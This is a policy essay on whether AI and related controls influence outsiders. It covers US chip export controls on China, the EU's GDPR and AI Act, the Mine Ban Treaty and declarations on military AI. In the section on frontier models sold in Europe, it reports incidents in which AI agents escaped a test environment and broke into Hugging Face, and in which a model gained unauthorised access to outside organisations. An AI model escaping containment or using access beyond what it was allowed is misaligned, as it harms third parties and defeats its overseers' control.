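China announced its first restrictions in July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules on ASML. The restrictions required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some car factories in the United States and Europe ran short within weeks.

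China took its largest step on 9 October 2025, when it added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. The claim over foreign-made goods closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China's step came after an American rule that extended trade blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. At the end of October, he and Xi agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its newest rule for a year, though China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

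The leaders later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. American officials have tried to reduce the dependence, in part through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supplies of chips and rare earths. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China can probably use this threat again before they are ready.

CoCom's members had little to fear from retaliation of this kind. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that the Cold War blocs traded little with each other, which made the embargo more effective.

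### How far behind is China?

The controls have left China short of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Estimates of the shortage vary with what is counted. The research group Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the findings, put China's share of world AI compute at about 10 percent. A United Nations scientific panel looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers and put the US share at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese engineer quoted in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) gave figures of 46 percent for the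 United States and 21 percent for China, but these were for computing capacity in general.

According to Epoch's figures, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their total computing performance, so its average chip does roughly half as much as the average chip elsewhere. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

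Chinese chipmakers have nonetheless won much of their home market. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of AI chip sales in China, with Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon all gaining. Developers still rely on Nvidia to train the most capable models, according to the article.

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The compute used to train leading models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, so if progress depended on compute alone, a country with one-seventh of America's compute would trail by roughly 15 months.

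### Getting around the controls

Good engineering explains some of the difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base for its R1 model, released in January 2025, on about 2,000 H800 chips, far fewer than its American competitors used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites R1 as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent highly capable models. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

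Smuggling supplies more chips. Gomes describes an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

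Chinese companies could also rent computing power in Malaysia or Thailand, often legally, which is what the November 2026 rule is meant to stop.

Distillation requires no smuggled chips. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique, and nobody outside these companies knows how much it contributed to their models. Because it requires a stronger model to copy, it is better for staying close to the leader than for overtaking it. The Soviet bloc had the same problem when it copied IBM computers.

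### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters say the controls have slowed China down. China has many engineers, plenty of electricity and companies willing to spend, so with free access to Nvidia's best chips it might have caught up by now. Chinese companies' willingness to smuggle chips and rent them abroad suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate replacement.

Critics say the controls helped create a parallel supply chain. Beijing had subsidised chipmaking since well before 2022, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia and had little reason to try anything else. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia's chips, Huawei and others gained customers, revenue and engineers who write software for their chips. Nvidia used this argument to make its case for selling to China.

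Washington and its allies restrict both finished chips and the machines that make them. Banning finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while banning the machines limits what they can make for those customers. Huawei still depends on older machines for its processors and has struggled to get enough fast memory. It also obtained processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary until TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. American officials believe Huawei received more than two million of them. Part of China's apparent independence therefore rested on chips made in Taiwan. This evidence suggests that the machine controls, which needed Japan and the Netherlands, have been more useful than the ban on finished chips.

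Sales since January 2026 suggest that lifting a ban doesn't restore the old dependence. If denial alone had sustained demand for Chinese chips, reopening the market should have sent buyers back to Nvidia, but domestic chips still rose to more than half the market. This evidence is limited because Washington capped sales of the H200 and Beijing had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

The chips Chinese developers choose for training their best models, when they have a choice, would be better evidence of whether the controls work. If developers switched to Huawei's chips for that work, the controls would have lost most of their effect. So far they mostly haven't, which supports the view that the controls have bought time. The policy's value then depends on whether the AI systems that worry US officials arrive before China can make comparable chips in volume.

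### Nothing to comply with

American officials justified the chip controls mainly by the need to keep advanced computing from China's military. The controls were never meant to make Chinese AI safer. No Chinese company could get Nvidia's best chips by testing its models for dangerous abilities or letting inspectors in, and the licences of January 2026 required neither.

Under the earlier model of when a state benefits from joining, the trade loss from chip controls gives China no reason to comply, because China bears it whatever it does about safety. The controls offered China no exemption like the one Colombia received from the ozone treaty's trade bans.

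China's controls on rare-earth exports won it some relief from the chip controls, which no safety measure could have done. When the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, but the reported terms did not make access to chips depend on it.

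## The spread of European Union data and AI rules

The European Union (EU) lets any foreign company sell to its roughly 450 million people if the company meets European rules, whereas Chinese companies could not gain access to Nvidia's best chips by making their AI safer. Some companies that meet the EU's rules then apply them worldwide, and some governments copy them into their own laws. Bradford (2012) named this spread the "Brussels Effect" in a paper of the same title.

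### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford, a legal scholar, argues that the EU can regulate world markets without negotiating with other governments or threatening them with sanctions. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this:

- The market is so large that global companies can't afford to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to make its rules work.
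- It is willing to make them strict. A company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell everywhere else too.
- The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay in Europe, while capital can go to another financial centre.
- Companies find it costly to make different versions for different markets.

The last condition best explains why a company would follow European rules outside Europe. Sometimes it has no choice. For example, two companies can't merge in America while staying separate in Europe. In other cases a second version costs too much, or the company doesn't want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

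Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies apply European rules worldwide, and a de jure effect when foreign governments adopt similar laws. Either can happen without the other. A company may follow European rules in a country that has no similar law, and a government can copy the law but exempt itself.

Bradford describes this influence as peaceful, but critics such as ITIF, in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), call it coercion through market access. Each description fits part of the process. A company must follow the EU's rules to sell to European customers, and it faces fines if it breaks them. If it then follows the same rules in Brazil, where nobody requires it to, the rules spread by diffusion.

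### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, including to foreign companies that serve or track people in Europe. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms of service with its Irish subsidiary to terms with the American parent company, which put them outside the law's coverage.

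*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2019 Princeton thesis on popular websites, which found that 58 percent offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. But California had passed a similar privacy law in 2018, so some of these sites may have been preparing for that.

Adequacy decisions give foreign governments a separate incentive. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there from the EU almost as freely as within it. Otherwise they usually need special contracts and must check whether local law undermines those contracts. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that adequate means "essentially equivalent" to European protection. The Commission looks at a country's privacy law, the independence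 of its regulator, people's remedies in court and the government's own access to data. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

Several countries changed their rules to qualify for an EU adequacy decision. New Zealand amended its privacy law in 2010 so that companies couldn't route European data through it to countries with weaker protection, and got its decision in 2012. South Korea's talks had stalled because its data protection commission lacked independence and enforcement powers. Korea gave the commission both in 2020 and got its decision the following year. This is good evidence that the incentive worked, because Korea removed the obstacle the European Commission had identified. Korean companies also had a reason to support the reform, which let them use data more freely once they had replaced names and other identifiers.

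Japan gave up less. Before the EU recognized its data protection as adequate in 2019, Japan adopted supplementary rules that bind companies handling data from Europe, so some European data gets stronger protection in Japan than Japanese data does. Governments can sometimes keep separate rules for European data, much as companies can sometimes keep a separate version of a product for Europe.

Adequacy can't explain most of the spread. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, but only about fifteen countries and territories had an adequacy decision. Some of the others may have hoped for one later. Bradford suggests that European laws also spread because they are detailed and available in many languages, so governments with few specialists can easily copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some scholars attribute much of the spread to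 an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether governments copied a law or responded separately to the same problem.

The United States has never passed a general federal privacy law, so the Commission accepted arrangements under which American companies promised to follow European principles. The Court of Justice struck down one arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, largely because of surveillance by American intelligence agencies. In October 2022 President Joe Biden ordered limits on that surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023. Thousands of American companies relied on the data flows these arrangements allowed, which gave Europe some influence over a foreign state's intelligence services. But the concession is fragile because a later president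 can revoke the order.

China took much of the European text for its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law. Like the GDPR, it gives people rights to see and delete their data, applies to some companies abroad and sets fines as a share of turnover. But the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is not independent of the Communist Party. Government bodies can use people's data without telling them if notifying them would impede official duties. Companies holding large amounts of data must store it in China, and can send it abroad only after passing a government security review. The law restrains companies and gives the state more control over them, while in Europe the same rights also restrain the state. China adopted the law without seeking an adequacy decision, so Europe could not press for changes by withholding one.

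### The AI Act and the 2022 forecast

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices. The Act covers providers selling in the EU, wherever they are based (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). It can also apply to a system that runs abroad if people in the EU use its output.

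During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

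Siegmann and Anderljung asked in 2022 whether an earlier draft of the AI Act would produce a Brussels effect. They adapted Bradford's conditions and added others, such as whether a few multinational companies dominate the market. They estimated that Europe made up at least 15 percent of the world AI market, which they thought was enough to keep most companies there.

In a simplified form of their model, a company that stays sells its European version everywhere if *D* is greater than *R* + *V*. *D* is the cost of maintaining a second version for the rest of the world. *R* is the revenue the company would lose by selling the European version there, and *V* is the extra cost of keeping that version compliant there.

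Suppose *R* is $200 million and *V* is $50 million. If the company can make the second version by switching off a filter, and *D* is $100 million, it will make two versions. If the second version needs its own training run, and *D* is $600 million, it will make only one. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split this early in development "early forking", and they expected European rules to spread furthest where compliance required such a split.

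They expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more local. For general-purpose models, they thought either outcome was possible. They doubted that the US federal government would copy the Act, but thought some American states and smaller countries might. They thought China might borrow rules for companies but was unlikely to restrain its own use of AI.

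### Signatures and delayed releases

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list.

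A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in another way. Signing probably makes compliance easier to show. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The signatures don't prove that Europe changed how these companies work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies for testing dangerous capabilities before the code existed, and its safety chapter resembles those policies. The code adds an outside authority that can ask whether a company did what it promised.

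In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the code as complying with the state's own rules. Siegmann and Anderljung had described this kind of lobbying, in which companies that already follow European rules press other governments to accept or adopt them. The following month California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But its sponsor had been working on AI safety bills since early 2024, so the law is weak evidence of European influence.

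Companies can also release products later in Europe, or not at all. Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from European users and companies in 2024. Apple launched its main AI features on European iPhones about six months late, and OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU more than two months after its American launch. Meta complained mainly about data protection and Apple about competition law, so these delays are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act. But they show that a company can easily treat Europe as a separate market when it only has to hold back a product.

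### South Korea's AI law

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it puts extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending. It also requires labels on AI-generated content, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing, and covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users.

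The Korean law is much milder, however. It bans no uses of AI, and its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The top fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the law is about supporting Korea's AI industry. Korea seems to have borrowed the European categories but not the strict rules attached to them, and the EU had nothing like an adequacy decision to offer in exchange for stricter rules.

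Other governments have done less or moved more slowly. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with European-style risk categories in December 2024, but the Senate vote alone did not make it law.

Governments also find it easier to copy a law than to build the expertise to enforce it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

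### American pressure and the delay

The US government has treated European digital rules as a trade issue. In February 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and taxes that burden American technology companies. That summer, Bertuzzi reported, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign the code. In December the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify. Nordhaus's model of a carbon club assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but in this case the United States, an ally, has threatened to do so.

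In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the EU finalised in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the package deferred these duties by 16 months. Most had been due in August 2026 and now apply from December 2027, with some following in 2028.

American pressure may have contributed, but European companies wanted a delay too. Kaplan cited a petition from more than 40 large businesses to "stop the clock". The technical standards companies needed for compliance were also late. The Commission denied giving in to Washington, and no public evidence shows which reason mattered most.

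Because of the delay, nobody can yet test the most specific part of the 2022 forecast, which concerned high-risk products. The delay also gives governments elsewhere less reason to copy duties that Europe has postponed. The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

### Frontier models sold in Europe

Several of Bradford's conditions hold for American developers. Europe is a large market for them, and its rules are stricter than the voluntary US federal framework, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release. The European duties apply once a developer sells a model in Europe, even if it trained the model in Texas.

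Safety testing is also costly to split by market. A developer that has tested whether a model can help make a biological weapon has no reason to repeat the test for each country, or to discard the results outside Europe. If the developer makes the model safer during training, customers everywhere get the safer model. However, a company can switch on extra filters for European users alone.

Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the conditions. When the enforcement powers took effect, the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, had also struggled to access some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Europe has no developer to match the leading American ones, so a ban on their best models would hurt European users as well. Companies know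 this, which makes a ban, the Commission's most severe threat, less credible.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the Act's first test. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

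Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was asking both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The EU can evidently make foreign developers answer questions, but it has yet to show that it can make one change a model or keep it off the market.

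Chinese developers are harder for the EU to influence. Some of the best ones release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commission can act against a company's sales in Europe, but it can't recall copies already on other people's computers. The threat of losing European sales also puts little pressure on a developer that earns little from them.

### Models that never enter the market

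The investigation of the two incidents may depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents. The opposing argument is that developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's life, including before release. That argument is strongest if the company later sells the model in Europe.

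Companies may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use and gives several arguments that it does. For example, the Act counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service, so a developer whose European staff use an internal system might fall under it. A company could weaken that argument by keeping the system and its users outside Europe. California's 2025 law, by contrast, expressly covers risks from internal use.

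The Act has even less influence over armed forces and intelligence agencies. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it, so it doesn't bind even European armies when they use AI only for these purposes. If a Chinese state laboratory trains a model for the armed forces and never offers it abroad, it loses no European sales by ignoring the Act. The laboratory's trade loss in the earlier model of when an outsider complies is therefore zero, and a larger market or stricter rules would not change that.

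European rules might still affect some military AI indirectly. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed the code's safety chapter. If the military buys a version of a model also sold in Europe, it may benefit from tests done for the European market. But the company can alter the military version afterwards, and the Commission has no right to inspect it.

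The United States changed its surveillance rules to keep data flowing from Europe, so market access can sometimes influence a state's security agencies. But the GDPR made that access depend partly on what those agencies did with the data, whereas the AI Act doesn't make a company's right to sell depend on how its government uses AI.

Bradford expected the EU to negotiate where its market power fell short. In November 2026 the EU was again pushing for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

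## The landmine ban and declarations on military AI

The EU's AI Act exempts armed forces, but the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, applies to them. It bans antipersonnel mines, which armies had used for decades. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty imposes no trade penalty on outsiders, so it can influence them mainly through their reputations. Most outsiders refrained from using mines for about two decades, but that restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and five members have left the treaty.

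### A ban without the great powers

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips a wire. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict mines through a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, which let states that relied on mines block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities and activists, lobbied governments to accept. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

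Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot exempt themselves from any part of the treaty.

Leaving out the great powers made these strict terms possible. The United States had asked for exceptions for the Korean Peninsula, where mines help protect South Korea from invasion, and for mines that guard U.S. anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign.

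The treaty changed a great deal among its members. By late 2025 it had 166 members, and 94 had finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report.

### How stigma is supposed to work

Stigma is a form of diffusion that makes a practice so disgraceful that even governments free to continue it hesitate. Campaigners first had to set mines apart from other weapons. They argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child and keeps killing for years after a war, and they brought survivors to meet diplomats and the press. The treaty then turned this moral claim into a rule simple enough for anyone to recognise a violation.

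A government that still uses mines has to explain itself at home and to its allies. Officials who already dislike mines gain an argument against colleagues who want to keep them. The campaign's researchers publish the names of users and producers every year. Unlike a country on the FATF's grey list, a country they name doesn't lose banking business, so the list matters only to governments that care what others think of them.

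The ban on helping others also affected the United States through its alliances. American forces had stored mines in several allied countries that joined the treaty, and removed those in Norway, Italy and Spain. An American commander who planned to lay mines alongside British or Canadian troops would have had to consider whether those troops could legally take part.

### What the outsiders did

The United States changed its landmine policy many times, but its conduct changed much less. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and Congress kept extending it. Bill Clinton set 2006 as a target for joining if the Pentagon could find alternatives. In 2004 George W. Bush dropped the target but promised to stop using mines that stay live indefinitely after 2010. Barack Obama renounced production and any use outside Korea in 2014. Donald Trump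 cancelled those limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022.

The only known American use of antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024 was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped making them in 1997 and was one of the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024. But in November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, which Landmine Monitor describes as an apparent reversal of the US moratorium on exporting them. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's limits on their use.

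China, India, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel, which were also outside the treaty, adopted some kind of export moratorium in the 1990s, and open trade in antipersonnel mines almost ended. More than 50 countries had once made the mines. By 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 producers, none of them treaty members, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were believed to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight, including China, are not known to be producing them but have not renounced production. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had come off the list without joining the treaty.

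China has also often voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the ban. Researchers once estimated China's stockpile at 110 million mines, but in 2014 Chinese officials put it at under five million. No outsider has been able to check either figure.

India and Russia were less restrained. During a crisis with Pakistan that began in December 2001, India laid an estimated two million mines along the border. Russia used mines in Chechnya and has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has used more mines in the past few years. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the latest Landmine Monitor found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. All but Ukraine are outsiders, and those four were already under heavy Western sanctions, so further disapproval probably had little effect on them.

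Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. They are a better measure of how outsiders behave than the total for all mines and other leftover explosives, which was 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. The total is a poor measure because it includes casualties from old munitions and from the homemade mines that armed groups lay.

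### Did they give up anything they needed?

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) and an earlier article, the political scientist Bower argues that a treaty can change the conduct of powerful states that reject it. In this account, a treaty is part of a wider society of states that expects certain behavior from its members. Once most states treat landmines as illegitimate, the others have to respond to that view even if they never accept the legal duty. Before the campaign, nearly every government had regarded mines as ordinary weapons. As evidence of the change, Bower notes that the United States and other outsiders restricted their mines, and that several of them endorsed a complete ban as a future goal.

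E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes that this influence was limited because some outsiders turned to other legal rules that let them keep using mines under narrower conditions. The main alternative was a 1996 protocol to the UN weapons convention, which China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted. It requires antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must usually destroy themselves within 30 days, and longer-lasting mines must lie in marked and guarded areas. An outsider could follow these rules and claim to be acting responsibly while still using mines.

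Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, reply that the outsiders gave up only what they did not need. The American case offers good evidence for this. The GAO reported in 2002 that US forces laid about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the Gulf War, and that the armed services had no evidence that the mines killed or injured enemy troops or limited their movements. In 1996 fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander in that war, publicly called a ban militarily responsible. The United States kept its exception for Korea, where its generals thought mines mattered most. India likewise laid its mines when it feared a war.

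The realist account is incomplete. In March 2014 Martin Dempsey, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that mines were an important tool for American forces, but Obama restricted them a few months later. If mines had been worthless, the military would have had no reason to defend them for two decades, and presidents would have found them easier to give up.

Stigma therefore seems to have affected outsiders when mines were somewhat useful to them and their governments cared what allies and voters thought. It is hard to credit the treaty itself with all of this, because the American export moratorium came before it and the campaign that produced the treaty had already begun to change opinion in Washington.

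### The members next to Russia

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's government announced the same intention in April. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They were the first in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine clearance charity MAG. UN News (2025) reports that the governments said they were leaving because their security had changed since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

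Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 and destroyed its stockpile of more than a million mines. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that it now plans to buy a million new ones. That is enough for about 750 per kilometre of its border with Russia. Finnish factories should begin production by 2028, but the full order will not arrive until the 2030s. Finland says it will keep the mines in storage in peacetime. Poland also plans to produce mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the two countries' combined plans in the millions.

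Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a member gives notice, but a member at war by then remains bound until the war ends. This clause was supposed to keep members from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but it also gives members that fear war a reason to leave while they are still at peace. Ukraine instead told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step Landmine Monitor regards as unlawful. Ukraine had also missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile.

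Eight treaty members had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally. Norway's decision to stay shows that a government can border Russia and still think the ban is worth keeping, although Norway's border with Russia is far shorter than Finland's.

Finland and Poland both joined the treaty in 2012, when Russia was already an outsider with a huge stockpile, so Russia's absence alone does not explain why these states left. They left after Russia had invaded a neighbour and its minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which made mines look much more useful. Stigma had not restrained Russia, and its neighbours concluded that their own restraint put them at a disadvantage.

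The damage has so far stayed local. The treaty now has 162 members, including Lebanon, which MAG reports joined recently despite its repeated conflicts with Israel, a non-member. But a rule that most countries accept can still fail where it matters most if the members who rely on an outsider's restraint stop expecting it.

### Four texts on military AI

Since 2023, governments have tried to set norms for military AI through declarations that are much less demanding than the mine treaty. None of these declarations is legally binding or bans a weapon, and governments endorse them instead of ratifying them.

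Most declarations on military AI came out of a series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. They agreed that military AI needed more international attention and that states should use it in line with international law. Israel attended but did not endorse the text, and the hosts did not invite Russia.

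At the same summit the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures. Under these, armed forces should:

- review new AI systems for compliance with international law
- have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences
- train operators not to trust the software too readily
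- define what each system is for and test it throughout its life
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners. China, Russia and India had not. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, restored that commitment in a longer "blueprint for action". The blueprint also covered risk assessments and keeping AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. About 60 governments endorsed it. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

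At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
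| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at A Coruña as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wanted responsible limits but none wanted to restrict itself while its adversaries stayed free. Hegseth had already stated this reason for racing more bluntly in a January 2026 strategy memo, which told the US military that moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

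### Has any outsider changed its conduct?

No public evidence shows that these texts changed how any state outside them builds or uses military AI. The nearest case is China, which declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. Two months later, in November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump issued a broader statement on the role of humans in military decisions in November 2026.

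China thus agreed directly with the United States, a rival, to something close to what it had declined to endorse at a summit of a hundred governments. The earlier texts may have supplied the wording and made the idea familiar. But American officials had pressed China on the point directly, and China had no known plan to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so the agreement probably did not require it to change anything.

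China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, have also become less willing to endorse general texts. China signed only the first and vaguest of them. The United States had organised its allies around the Political Declaration and endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but it did not endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026. South Korea and the Netherlands had more success at the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 with only Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution mainly asked governments for their views and encouraged more discussion.

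### Why software is harder to stigmatise than mines

Researchers can photograph a mine in the ground, identify its maker from the casing and interview the person it injured. But nobody can tell from a drone's wreckage whether an operator or the software chose the target. The same drone can operate either way, and a software update can switch it from one to the other overnight. The legal reviews and test results that the Political Declaration calls for stay in classified files.

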